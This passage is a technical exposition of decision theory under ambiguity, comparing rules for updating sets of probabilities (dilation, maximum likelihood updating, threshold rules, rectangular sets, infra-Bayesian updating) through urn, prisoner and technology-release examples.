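Adding a fair coin removes this immunity. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen describe an event G with a probability of 10% under one prior and 90% under another. Both priors treat a coin as fair and independent of G. Call it a "match" if G occurs and the coin lands heads, or if G doesn't occur and the coin lands tails. A match has a probability of exactly 1/2 under both priors. Learning that the coin landed heads widens that to a range of 10%–90%, because a match then occurs exactly when G does. Tails gives the same range, since a match then occurs exactly when G doesn't.

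A second coin extends the trick to ranges that lie on one side of 1/2. Suppose the probability that a technology is dangerous is between 5% and 30%, and an unrelated coin lands heads 40% of the time. The event "dangerous, or this coin lands heads" then has a range of 43%–58%. The probability that this event matches a fair coin is exactly 1/2 before the fair coin is tossed, and it dilates to 43%–58% after heads and 42%–57% after tails. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that the same can be done for any event whose range is wider than a single number and excludes 0 and 1. Anyone who admits fair coins and has an ambiguous set of priors is therefore subject to dilation.

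The events that dilate in these constructions are artificial, and few people would need to know their probabilities. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention real cases, including one in an expert system (software that reasons from stored expert knowledge), but in 1994 they had no measure of how often dilation affects events people care about. They advised statisticians neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it.

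To compare cases, Timothy Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman measured the extent of dilation by the smallest amount that any possible result would widen the range of probabilities. For the contaminated set with 10% free weight, this is 8.2 percentage points. Pedersen and Wheeler object that the measure can be above 0 when there is no dilation, because a range can become wider without containing all of the old range.

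### A published characterization that failed

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's two theorems leave a gap between what dilation requires and what guarantees it. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* claims to close that gap. According to the paper, an observation dilates A exactly when every possible outcome counts against A under all the priors whose updated probability for A is near the bottom of the new range, and counts for A under all those whose updated probability is near the top.

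Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, disprove this with a counterexample that uses two priors and their mixtures. The first prior gives probabilities of 3/24 to "A and B", 12/24 to "A without B", 8/24 to "B without A" and 1/24 to neither. The second gives the same four cases 5/24, 1/24, 1/24 and 17/24.

| Event | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|
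| A | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| A, given B | 27.3% | 83.3% |
| A, given not B | 92.3% | 5.6% |
| B | 45.8% | 25.0% |
| B, given A | 20.0% | 83.3% |
| B, given not A | 88.9% | 5.6% |

The claimed condition holds for A. If B occurs, for example, the bottom of the new range comes from the first prior, under which B counts against A, and the top comes from the second, under which B counts for A. The range for A widens by at least 18 points after either result, but this is not dilation, because when B occurs the range goes from 25%–62.5% to 27.3%–83.3%, which no longer contains 25%. The proof fails because the prior that gives A the lowest probability beforehand may not give it the lowest probability afterward. Here the second prior is lowest at first, and the first prior is lowest once B has occurred.

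Nielsen and Stewart had sent their example to Pedersen and Wheeler, who accepted it and repaired the theorem in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019). The repaired version compares each prior's revised probability with the lower or upper probability of the whole set, instead of with that prior's own earlier probability. It is true, but it comes close to restating the definition of dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already given a correct necessary and sufficient condition for observations with only two possible results.

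The example also shows that dilation can occur in only one direction, as the repair paper points out. Learning whether A occurs dilates B, from 25%–45.8% to 20%–83.3% or 5.6%–88.9%, but learning whether B occurs doesn't dilate A. Dilation differs in this way from evidential support under a single prior, where A raises the probability of B exactly when B raises the probability of A.

### Distention and constriction

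Dilation concerns the range of probabilities for one event. Stewart and Nielsen instead measure how far apart the priors are across all events. They define the distance between two priors as the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, and the spread of a set as the largest distance between any two of its members. An observation distends the set if every possible result increases this spread.

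Dilation doesn't imply distention. In the example of the match, the spread is 80 points both before the coin toss and after either result. The priors disagreed about G by that much from the start, and the toss only makes the match depend on G. Distention doesn't imply dilation either. Suppose one prior gives four states probabilities of 10%, 20%, 10% and 60%, and another gives them 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The spread is 10 points. After learning that the true state is one of the first two, their probabilities are 33% and 67% under one prior and 50% each under the other, a difference of about 17 points. Learning that it is one of the last two gives a difference of about 11 points. The spread increases in both cases, but no observation of these four states dilates any event.

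Theorems about how people come to agree as they share more evidence use this same distance. Stewart and Nielsen conclude that Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman were wrong to present dilation as the opposite of such agreement. Distention is a more suitable measure for someone with many questions to answer. When a decision depends on the probability of a single catastrophe, the range of probabilities for that event matters more, and distention may leave that range unchanged.

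Constriction is the opposite of dilation: the new range falls inside the old one. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, prove that under full Bayesian updating, no observation with finitely many possible results is guaranteed to produce it. By the averaging argument that rules out sure loss, at least one result must leave the bottom of the range no higher than it was. A person whose range is 5%–30% therefore can't know in advance that a study will give her a new range inside it, such as 10%–20%.

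She can still know that her range will narrow, provided that it also moves. Suppose her range is 40%–60% and a test gives the correct result 90% of the time, whether or not the event is true. A positive result moves the range to 86%–93%, and a negative one moves it to 7%–14%. Either way, the range narrows from 20 points to about 7 and no longer overlaps the old one. In a release decision where the event is that the system is dangerous, a positive result raises the upper probability of danger from 60% to 93%, and a negative one lowers it to 14%.

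The theorem has an exception that is mainly of mathematical interest. Caprio and Seidenfeld construct an observation with infinitely many possible results for a range from 0.4 to 0.6 that excludes both end points. Each result brings all the priors to the same number, strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The averaging argument doesn't apply because it requires a prior exactly at one end of the range.

Procedures other than Bayes' rule can easily constrict a range, sometimes with no evidence about the event. Caprio and Seidenfeld discuss a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot in which the members of a group repeatedly replace their own probabilities with a weighted average of everyone's. If two people begin at 40% and 60%, and each gives her own view a weight of 3/4, they move to 45% and 55%, then to 47.5% and 52.5%, and approach agreement at 50%.

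## Discarding priors that predicted the evidence badly

A decision maker can also narrow a range by discarding priors, and the evidence may give her a reason to. Each prior gave the evidence some probability in advance, so she can use the evidence to judge the priors as well as the event she cares about. People judge forecasters this way. If one forecaster gave a dry summer a 90% probability and another gave it 10%, a dry summer is a reason to trust the first one more next year.

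Bayesian reasoning also supports this. If a person weighted each prior by how likely it was to be correct, Bayes' rule would multiply each weight by the probability that the prior gave to the evidence. In Ellsberg's urn, the report "not yellow" had a probability of 1 if the urn held 60 black balls and 1/3 if it held none, so the report would triple the weight of the first possibility relative to the second. But the priors in a set have no weights, so a person can only count the evidence against a prior by dropping it.

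### Maximum likelihood updating

Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the priors that gave the observed event E its highest probability,

C*(E) = { p in C : p(E) = max q(E) over all q in C },

and then applies Bayes' rule to each of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, gave the rule an axiomatic basis and offered it as a foundation for classical statistics, where maximum likelihood is a standard method of estimation. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, compare it to a method that I. J. Good proposed, in which a statistician picks the prior that best predicts the data and then updates that one.

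In the urn example, the report "not yellow" has probability 1/3 + b, which is highest when b is 2/3. The decision maker therefore concludes that the urn has no yellow balls. The report was certain under that prior, so red stays at exactly 1/3 and black at 2/3. Full Bayesian updating gave red a range of 1/3 to 1.

The two rules also lead to different choices. If she updates every prior, she bets on red, which reverses her earlier preference for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Under maximum likelihood updating she bets on black, which reverses her earlier preference for red over black.

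Dempster's rule, from the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, gives the same answer here. It calculates the new upper probability of A as

U(A and E) / U(E),

which is (1/3) / 1 for red and (2/3) / 1 for black. Augustin and Schollmeyer show that the two rules agree whenever the set contains every distribution that fits its lower probabilities, and those satisfy L(A or B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) − L(A and B).

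Maximum likelihood updating and Dempster's formula can disagree for other sets of priors. Cheng gives an example with three priors and their mixtures. The first prior gives three states probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, the second gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the third gives each 1/3. Suppose the decision maker learns that the third state is false. The third prior gave this a probability of 2/3, higher than any other prior in the set, so maximum likelihood updating keeps only that prior and puts the first state at exactly 1/2. Dempster's formula gives the first state an upper probability of (1/2) / (2/3), or 3/4, and by symmetry a lower probability of 1/4.

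### Pessimism and the best prize

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a person's choices. As Pires explains, they had her rank options after learning E as she ranked them earlier when each also paid the best possible prize if E failed. To choose between red and black after learning "not yellow", she uses her earlier ranking of the two bets when yellow also won $100. That was Ellsberg's second pair, where she preferred "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so she now bets on black.

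They called this pessimistic because she acts as if she would have won the best prize had E not occurred. It leads to maximum likelihood because the worst prior for someone hoping for a prize outside E is the one that makes E most probable. If she instead imagined the worst prize outside E, she would keep the priors that gave E its lowest probability. Wang (2003) reports their result that, in the related theory of non-additive probabilities, only these two assumptions lead to updated choices that that theory can describe.

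Gong and Meng, like Augustin and Schollmeyer, call the same rule optimistic because it relies on the priors that fit the evidence best. This second description is closer to the rule's effect on choices, since Kovach shows that the more priors a person discards after an event, the less ambiguity-averse her choices become.

The derivation from the best prize fails for some maxmin decision makers, including one with Cheng's three-state set of priors. Suppose a bet pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Under maximum likelihood updating, the bet is worth 1/2 to her once she learns that the third state is false. If the derivation held, she would value the bet beforehand as much as a sure 1/2 in the first two states, provided that both options pay the best prize in the third. But if the best prize is 1, the bet is worth 1/2 and the alternative is worth 2/3. The two are equal only if they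 pay 2 or more in the third state.

Cheng's axiom therefore requires only that, for each option, the two match for every prize above some level. Cheng proves that this axiom characterizes maximum likelihood updating for maxmin decision makers in general, the first such characterization. The proof assumes there is no upper limit on the utility of prizes, so someone who thinks utility is bounded can reject it.

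### Rules between the two extremes

Many people would want to drop the worst predictors without trusting only the best one. Cheng's relative maximum likelihood rule moves the whole set toward the best predictors by a fraction α before applying Bayes' rule:

C_α(E) = { αp + (1 − α)q : p in C*(E), q in C }.

The rule is full Bayesian updating when α is 0 and maximum likelihood updating when α is 1. In the urn example, applying it amounts to concluding that there are at most 60(1 − α) yellow balls, so the updated probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1/(2α + 1).

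Kovach's rule sets a threshold ρ between 0 and 1 and keeps a prior p if

p(E) ≥ ρ × max q(E) over all q in C.

In the urn example, the probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1/(3ρ), as long as ρ is at least 1/3. Augustin and Schollmeyer discuss the same rule and trace it to the statistician Marco Cattaneo. Economists have used repeated tests of this kind to study long-run learning.

The two rules can give the same range in the urn example, but they differ for Kate, the investor whose three experts assigned probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12 to the bad news about unemployment. Her set of priors includes every mixture of the experts' views.

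| Rule | Red, after "not yellow" | Shrinking economy, after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 33%–100% | 20%–64% |
| Cheng, α = 1/2 | 33%–50% | 43%–64% |
| Kovach, ρ = 2/3 | 33%–50% | 20%–64% |
| Maximum likelihood | 33% | 64% |

With α at 1/2, Kate drops the second expert's view, which gave the news a probability of 5/6, but keeps an equal mixture of the first and third, which gave it only 2/3. Kovach rules this out with an axiom that anyone who keeps a prior must also keep every prior that predicted the evidence better. A second axiom concerns choices before and after an event E. Suppose a person would rather have an uncertain option if E happens and a sure payoff otherwise than have the sure payoff in every case. Once E has happened, she must still prefer the uncertain option to the sure payoff.

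Both parameters express how willing the decision maker is to discard priors, and she sets them herself. Kovach suggests a lower ρ when the decision maker finds a source unreliable. Cheng also lets α vary with the event, which fits some laboratory results on good and bad news. In a public decision, this freedom is a weakness unless someone fixes the parameter before the evidence arrives, because a regulator who chose ρ after seeing a test result could often pick a value that gave the conclusion they wanted.

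Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, models a person who is more confident in some beliefs than in others. When she receives information, she keeps the conditional beliefs she is more confident in and gives up only those she is less confident in. Kovach notes that the threshold rule is a special case of this model.

A compromise between the two extremes can produce a choice that neither of them would. Kovach describes an urn with three priors and their mixtures:

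| Prior | Red | Black | Yellow | Red, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 45% | 10% | 50% |
| Second | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Third | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

After she learns "not yellow", full Bayesian updating makes bets on red and black worth 0.25 each, and maximum likelihood updating makes them worth 0.50 each. When ρ is 1/2, the third prior fails the test but the second passes, so the range for red becomes 30%–75%. The bet on red is then worth 0.30 and the bet on black 0.25, so she strictly prefers red.

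### Rules that end with a single probability

Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, describes a person who has a best guess π and a set of priors that she can't rule out. When E happens, she finds the priors that gave E its highest probability. Among their posteriors, she adopts the one closest to what Bayes' rule would have made of her best guess. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing distributions.)

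Let the blocks be the smallest events whose probabilities she is sure of, such as "red" and "black or yellow" in the urn. If the set meets some technical conditions, a state s in block K gets the new probability

[π(s) / π(E and K)] × [U(E and K) / Σ U(E and K′)],

where the sum runs over all the blocks K′ that E doesn't rule out. Within a block, she keeps the proportions of her best guess, and between blocks she uses the upper probabilities. Suppose she knows that the urn has at least 20 black and 10 yellow balls, and guesses 40 and 20. After "not yellow", red gets (1/3) / (1/3 + 5/9), or 3/8. Bayes' rule applied to her best guess alone would give 3/7.

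This rule doesn't require choosing a parameter like α or ρ, but its result depends on the best guess and on how wide the set is. The model describes someone who chooses by a single probability both before and after the evidence. Suleymanov aims to separate how people learn under ambiguity from how much they dislike it, so the rule doesn't give a maxmin decision maker a new worst case.

*A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information* (Tang 2020) proposes a rule designed to prevent dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a message reports the result. The message is true if a ball drawn from an urn is red and false if it is blue, and nobody knows the share r of red balls. After the message "tails", the probability of tails is r, so full Bayesian updating widens it from exactly 1/2 to the range from 0 to 1.

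Maximum likelihood updating doesn't prevent dilation here. The message "tails" has a probability of 1/2 whatever r is, so every prior predicted it equally well and none is discarded. The same is true of the two linked coin tosses, since every prior gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2. Discarding priors can prevent dilation only if the priors assign different probabilities to the evidence.

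Tang's conditional maximum likelihood rule instead maximizes the likelihood separately for each state:

P(s | signal) = max p(s and signal) / Σ max p(s′ and signal),

where each maximum is over the priors and the sum is over the states. If the coin landed tails, the message "tails" is most probable when r is 1, and if it landed heads, when r is 0. Each maximum is 1/2, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. The rule always gives a single probability, and the order of independent signals makes no difference.

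But the rule combines assumptions that can't all be true, and its result can contradict every prior. In one of Tang's examples, three states each have a probability of 1/3. Under every prior in the set, a certain signal raises the probability of the first state to 4/9, and the priors differ only in the resulting probabilities of the other two. The rule leaves the first state at 1/3. If that state were a danger, someone using the rule would miss a warning that holds under every prior. The rule also requires a single prior over the states, so it can't be used when the probability of danger itself is ambiguous.

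### How a nearly worthless test can justify release

The technology in the earlier example has a probability of danger between 5% and 30%, and the precaution threshold is 15%. One test clears 90% of safe technologies and 30% of dangerous ones. A second test clears 90% of safe technologies and 89% of dangerous ones, so it is nearly useless.

| Result | Full Bayesian | Maximum likelihood | Cheng, α = 0.7 | Kovach, ρ = 0.8 |
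|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes useful test | 1.7%–12.5% | 1.7% | 1.7%–4.5% | 1.7%–12.5% |
| Fails useful test | 27%–75% | 75% | 67%–75% | 65%–75% |
| Passes nearly worthless test | 4.9%–29.8% | 4.9% | 4.9%–12.4% | 4.9%–29.8% |
| Fails nearly worthless test | 5.5%–32% | 32% | 24%–32% | 5.5%–32% |

If the technology passes the nearly worthless test, a maximum likelihood updater goes from a 5%–30% range for the probability of danger to a single value, 4.9%, and releases the technology. A pass had a probability of 89.95% under the most optimistic prior and 89.7% under the most pessimistic. Because of this difference of a quarter of a percentage point, she discards every prior but the most optimistic. If the technology had failed, she would have put the probability of danger at 32%. She therefore knows before the test that her ambiguity will disappear, even though the test provides almost no evidence.

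Cheng's rule has the same weakness because α fixes how far the set moves, however small the difference between the priors' predictions. Someone applying the rule could choose a low α for weak tests, but how far the set moves would then depend on their judgment. Kovach's threshold depends on the size of the difference, so his rule keeps the whole set when the technology passes either test. It discards priors only when the technology fails the useful test. The most optimistic prior gave that failure a probability of 13%, and the most pessimistic gave it 28%.

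Even a useful test can lead the maximum likelihood rule to discard the correct prior. If the correct probability of danger is 30%, the technology passes the useful test 72% of the time, and the rule discards that prior after every pass. The argument from weights supports a much smaller change than discarding the 30% prior. Someone who gave the 5% and 30% priors equal weight before the test would give them weights of 55% and 45% after a pass.

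### What happens to ambiguity aversion

Heyen also compares bets on two of the three-ball urns described earlier, in which the third ball is black or white. A fair coin decided the third ball's color in the first urn, and nobody knows how the color was decided in the second. A maxmin decision maker allows the probability that the second urn's third ball is black to be anything from 0 to 1. To her, a bet that pays 1 if she draws black is worth 1/2 on the first urn and 1/3 on the second, so she prefers the first.

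She then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and replaced. For the first urn, the probability that the third ball is black rises to 2/3, so the bet is worth 5/9, or about 0.56. For the second, the threshold test with ρ at 0.8 again leaves that probability between 75% and 100%, so the bet is worth at least 7/12, or about 0.58. She prefers the second, ambiguous urn, although she saw the same evidence from both.

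As in Heyen's comparison of two people, the extreme priors in the wider set cause the reversal, and whether it happens depends on the threshold. After one draw, the bottom of the range for the third ball is 2 − 1/ρ, which exceeds 2/3 only if ρ is above 3/4. After two black draws from each urn, any ρ above 5/8 is enough. The extra confidence comes from the rule, because she got no more evidence from the ambiguous urn than from the other one. This also answers a defender who says that she simply learned more about the urn she knew less about.

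### Sure loss and how the information arrived

In the three prisoners problem, Dempster's rule can produce sure loss, since A's probability of parole rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. A milder rule may avoid this. With Kovach's threshold ρ, A's new range runs from (2ρ − 1)/(2ρ) to 1/2 when ρ is at least 1/2. The lower end is above 1/3 only if ρ is above 3/4. At ρ = 0.9, the range is 44%–50% after either name, so A faces sure loss. At ρ = 0.6, it is 17%–50%, which is dilation. Under Cheng's rule, sure loss begins when α is above 1/2. Tang's and Suleymanov's formulas both give 1/2 after either name, so they avoid dilation here but produce sure loss.

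Gong and Meng compare full Bayesian updating, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, which keeps the priors that gave the evidence its lowest probability. The Geometric rule lowers A's probability of parole to 0 after either name, so it produces sure loss in the opposite direction. They also prove that if an observation with two possible results dilates an event under either Dempster's rule or the Geometric rule, it constricts the event under the other. (This holds for sets whose lower probabilities satisfy the inequality above.)

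They think a rule should avoid sure loss and be able to learn from complete ignorance, but none of the three rules does both. Full Bayesian updating avoids sure loss but can't narrow a probability range of 0 to 1. Dempster's rule can narrow that range but allows sure loss, and the Geometric rule can't narrow it and also allows sure loss. Augustin and Schollmeyer find the same trade-off for threshold rules, which can learn from complete ignorance but violate Walley's coherence.

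Gong and Meng trace these differences to assumptions about how the information came to be reported. In an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer is to fight a wrestler, nobody has any idea who will win, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness then says that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster's rule narrows the boxer's chance of winning from 0–100% to exactly 1/2, and it would do the same if the witness had said the opposite. Full Bayesian updating leaves the boxer's chance at 0–100% and dilates the chance of heads from 1/2 to the same range.

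The witness may mean that he watched both events and happened to see them match, which gives us no information about the boxer's chances. Or he may mean that he learned the coin decides the fight, in which case the boxer's chance of winning is 1/2. Gong and Meng argue that full Bayesian updating suits the first meaning and Dempster's rule the second. Anyone who picks one of these rules is therefore assuming the corresponding meaning, even without considering which is true.

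The urn result depends on a similar assumption, because the same words can be different evidence if the assistant chooses them by a different rule. So far, he has always reported whether the ball was yellow. Suppose instead that he must name either black or yellow as a color the ball doesn't have, and tosses a fair coin to choose if the ball is red. He then says "not yellow" with probability 1/6 + b, and maximum likelihood updating gives red a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/3. Under full Bayesian updating, the range becomes 1/5 to 1.

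Augustin and Schollmeyer use a related distinction between focusing and revision. A doctor who learns a patient's age is focusing when she looks at a different row of the same statistics, which she has no reason to doubt. Full Bayesian updating is the rule for focusing. If the hospital's records show far more deaths than the statistics predicted, she has a reason for revision, and discarding priors makes sense.

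The choice of rule doesn't always affect the decision. In Gong and Meng's last version of the prisoners' story, the guard says that B will be executed and then lets A trade places with C. Full Bayesian updating gives A a chance of parole between 0 and 1/2, and C a chance between 1/2 and 1. Dempster's rule gives each of them 1/2, and the Geometric rule gives A a chance of 0 and C a chance of 1. Under all three rules, trading doesn't lower A's chance of parole.

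## Keeping to the plan made before the evidence

Someone who expects evidence can decide in advance how she will respond to each possible result. If she has a single prior and uses Bayes' rule, she has no reason to abandon her best plan when the result arrives. If she has a set of priors and chooses by the worst case, she may have reason to abandon it, as happened in Ellsberg's urn under both full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating. Abandoning the plan in this way violates dynamic consistency, which matters to anyone, such as an AI developer or regulator, who announces in advance how test results will settle a decision.

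### Why the worst prior changes

Reversals happen because the worst prior for a whole plan may not be the worst prior after each result. Cheaheon Lim gives an example in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*. An official must approve or reject a policy for her own population after seeing a study of another. The policy's effect in the study population is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and its effect in her own population is within 1 of that. She also believes that the average effect in her own population is exactly 0, so if she expects an effect of t in her population when the study population's effect is +2, she must expect −t when it is −2. Her priors allow any t from 1 to 3. The study reports "good" or "bad" and is correct with probability p, where p is at least 1/2.

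Suppose she approves whatever the study reports. Her loss is the effect with its sign reversed, and rejecting the policy would lose nothing. Before the study, every prior gives approval an expected loss of 0. After a bad report, the expected loss is pt − (1 − p)t = (2p − 1)t, which is largest when t is 3. After a good report, approval has an expected gain of (2p − 1)t, which is smallest when t is 1. The two reports are equally likely, so the average of the worst-case losses is

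½ × 3(2p − 1) − ½ × (2p − 1) = 2p − 1.

| Study is correct | Worst-case loss beforehand | After "bad" | After "good" | Average afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% of the time | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% of the time | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The average grows as the study becomes more informative, although approval had the same worst-case loss before the study in every row. No single prior gives these averages, because the worst case is calculated with t equal to 3 after a bad report and 1 after a good one.

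If the official can respond to the study, she will approve the policy after a good report and reject it after a bad one, whether she decides before or after seeing the report, so she doesn't yet reverse a plan. But suppose that p is 75% and that approval also brings a guaranteed benefit of 1. Before the study, approving regardless of the report is worth 1 under every prior, while approving only after a good report is worth 0.75 in the worst case, so she plans to approve regardless. But after a bad report, approval is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the worst case, so she abandons her plan and rejects the policy.

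The plan does not conflict with the later choice when the same prior is worst before and after the evidence. This happens with the technology that has a 5% to 30% probability of danger and the test that clears 90% of safe technologies and 30% of dangerous ones. The plan to release after a pass has a worst-case value of 0.12, under the prior that puts danger at 30%. After a pass, that prior is still the worst for release, so the decision maker carries out her plan.

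### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prevent reversals by restricting the set of priors that a person starts with. Suppose she will learn whether B is true. Her set is rectangular if, for any members m, p and q, it also contains

m(B) × p(· | B) + m(not B) × q(· | not B).

This combination takes its forecast of the evidence from one prior and its posteriors from two others. Epstein and Schneider prove that, under their other axioms, a person who follows maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is rectangular and she updates every prior. A rectangular set contains a prior that combines the worst cases after each result, so reasoning backward from the results gives the same answer as evaluating the whole plan at the start.

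A person can make any set of priors rectangular by adding the missing combinations. The official would add a prior that behaves as if t were 3 after a bad report and 1 after a good one. Approving regardless of the report would then be worth only 0.5 beforehand, less than the 0.75 from approving only after a good report. She would therefore plan from the start to reject after a bad report. But the added prior gives the policy an average effect of −0.5 in her population, and she had ruled out every average except 0.

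The same thing happens in Ellsberg's urn. Epstein and Schneider consider someone who thinks the urn holds between 15 and 45 black balls and who will learn whether the ball drawn is yellow. In the smallest rectangular set containing her priors, the probability of red ranges from 20% to 56%, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The worst-case value of "black or yellow" drops from 2/3 to 4/9, below the 1/2 for "red or yellow", so she no longer chooses as Ellsberg predicted. If she were instead going to learn whether the ball is red, her original set would already be rectangular. Her beliefs about the urn would therefore depend on which question she expects the assistant to answer.

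Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency is problematic in this case. They defend the enlargement elsewhere by distinguishing the distributions a person considers possible from the set she uses to evaluate choices. The set she uses can also reflect her reasoning backward from later decisions. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the enlargement as a precautionary reassessment in which a group adds experts until its set becomes rectangular.

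The objection is weaker when people form their beliefs one step at a time. Suppose an investor thinks only that a price has a 40% to 60% chance of rising each day, whatever happened before. The set of all priors that fit this description is rectangular from the start, and she has no reason to reject any of them.

### When the posteriors average back to the priors

Lim offers a way to check whether updating has brought in beliefs that a person rejected. Each possible result leads to a set of posteriors. The test is to pick one posterior from each set, average them weighted by the probabilities of the results, and repeat this for every possible combination of picks. If the averages make up exactly the original set of priors, the priors satisfy a condition that Lim calls Aumann plausibility. A single prior always satisfies it.

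The condition applies only if the probability of each result is the same under every prior. This excludes Ellsberg's urn, where the probability of the report "not yellow" ranged from 1/3 to 1. It also excludes an informative safety test when the probability of danger differs between priors, because the probability of a pass then differs too.

Lim proves that if the priors agree about the data, the condition holds exactly when the ambiguity is "partially identified". This means that the priors must give the same probabilities to everything the data could reveal. They may disagree about what the data can't reveal, but any view they allow in one case must be compatible with any view they allow in another.

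The official's priors fail this requirement. The study can help her learn whether the policy worked in the study population, but not how much her own population differs. Because she insists on an average effect of 0, an expected effect of 3 in the good case must go with one of −3 in the bad case. If she dropped that belief, she could combine any expected effect from 1 to 3 in the good case with any from −3 to −1 in the bad case. Without the extra benefit of 1, the worst-case loss from approving regardless of the result would then be 1 before the study and would average 1 after it, however reliable the study was.

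Lim uses the plan made before the data as the benchmark, and recommends updating every prior and then choosing by the worst case only when ambiguity is partially identified. This guarantees that options that don't depend on the data keep their value. It doesn't guarantee dynamic consistency, because the worst prior may change from one result to another, so a plan that responds to the data can still look worse afterward. Lim accepts this as genuine caution, since the additional beliefs concern only matters that the data can't test.

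A contaminated set qualifies if its free weight can move only between possibilities that the data can't distinguish. If the free weight can go anywhere, as in the earlier example, the set doesn't qualify because its priors disagree about how likely the evidence is.

### Letting the plan determine which priors to keep

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep the original set of priors and the original plan, and adjust the updating instead. Their main rule discards as few priors as dynamic consistency allows:

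1. Find the priors under which the plan is at least as good as every available alternative that would have paid the same if the evidence had been different.
2. Take the lowest expected utility that any of these priors gives the plan after the evidence.
3. Keep every prior that gives the plan at least that much, and apply Bayes' rule to it.

After a bad report, the official's planned approval is worth 1 − t/2, which is at least as good as rejection if t is 2 or less. She discards every prior with a larger t and approves as planned. Every prior gave the bad report a probability of 1/2, so she has no evidence against the priors she discards. She discards them only because they favor rejection over her plan.

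The result also depends on which options are available. Hanany and Klibanoff use an urn with 120 balls. With the colors changed to match Ellsberg's, 40 are red, 30 to 50 are black and the rest are yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the decision maker can bet on red to win 1, bet on black to win 1, or take 19/36 either way. Her best plan is to bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays 1.

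| Prize if the ball is yellow | Planned bet | Probability of red after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red | 52.8%–57.1% |
| 1 | Black | 44.4%–47.2% |

In both cases she hears the same report and has the same choices left, but the two ranges don't overlap. Without the option of 19/36, both would include 50%. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that any dynamically consistent rule must depend on the menu in this way if it applies to all sets of priors and always gives the decision maker a new set to use with maxmin. When the set of priors is rectangular, their rule discards none of them and agrees with full Bayesian updating.

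Their version of dynamic consistency requires only that the chosen plan remain best. They show that no such rule can also preserve the person's earlier ranking of all the alternatives.

### Counting what was at stake elsewhere

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents developed by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, preserves the whole ranking by keeping more information than a set of posteriors. With each prior, it records the expected payoff from the branches that did not occur. Suppose the decision maker learns E, and her plan would have paid g(s) in each state s outside E. An option f then has the value

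min { Σ p(s) · f(s) over states in E + Σ p(s) · g(s) over states outside E : p in C }.

Kosoy and Appel also rescale these values, which doesn't change their order. The formula gives the worst-case value, before the evidence, of the whole plan with f included, so the options rank the same after the evidence as before it. Infra-Bayesian updating uses what the person would have received in the branches that did not occur, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's derivation of maximum likelihood updating assumed the best possible prize there.

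When t is 3, approval looks worst after a bad report, but a good report would also have paid the most. For the official, approval therefore has the value

½(1 − t/2) + ½(1 + t/2) = 1

under every prior. Rejection has the value ½(1 + t/2), which is 0.75 in the worst case, so she approves as planned without discarding any priors.

A drawback of keeping to the plan is that payoffs she can no longer receive affect her choice. Someone who has heard the bad report might reasonably ask why the gains from a good one should make approval acceptable. A defender of the plan can answer that she chose it to limit the worst case for the whole policy, and that evaluating each result separately combines pessimistic assumptions that can't all be true.

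### Planning for one's own reversals

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that such problems show that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. In one of their examples, a person can pay to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 10 before someone draws a ball from the urn. If she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she chooses whether to win 10 on red or on black.

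By maxmin, paying and planning to bet on black is worth 20/3 minus the price, and not paying and planning to bet on red is worth 10/3. At a price of 3, she pays, so dynamic consistency requires her to bet on black. At a price of 4, she doesn't pay, and she bets on red. When she chooses a color, she can't recover the payment and it no longer affects what either bet will pay, yet it determines her choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk cost fallacy. They think beliefs should change only in response to facts, and suggest that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit that serves people well when an opponent can manipulate the odds.

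Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a theory can't fully combine an unrestricted attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and choices that depend only on what can still happen. He prefers to give up dynamic consistency and use consistent planning. A person who plans this way predicts what she will want to do after each result, including any reversals, and chooses the best plan that she will actually follow.

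The official can foresee that she will reject the policy after a bad report, so she values her prospects at 0.75 instead of 1. She would give up as much as 0.25 to commit herself to approving it, and might even refuse free evidence for the same reason.

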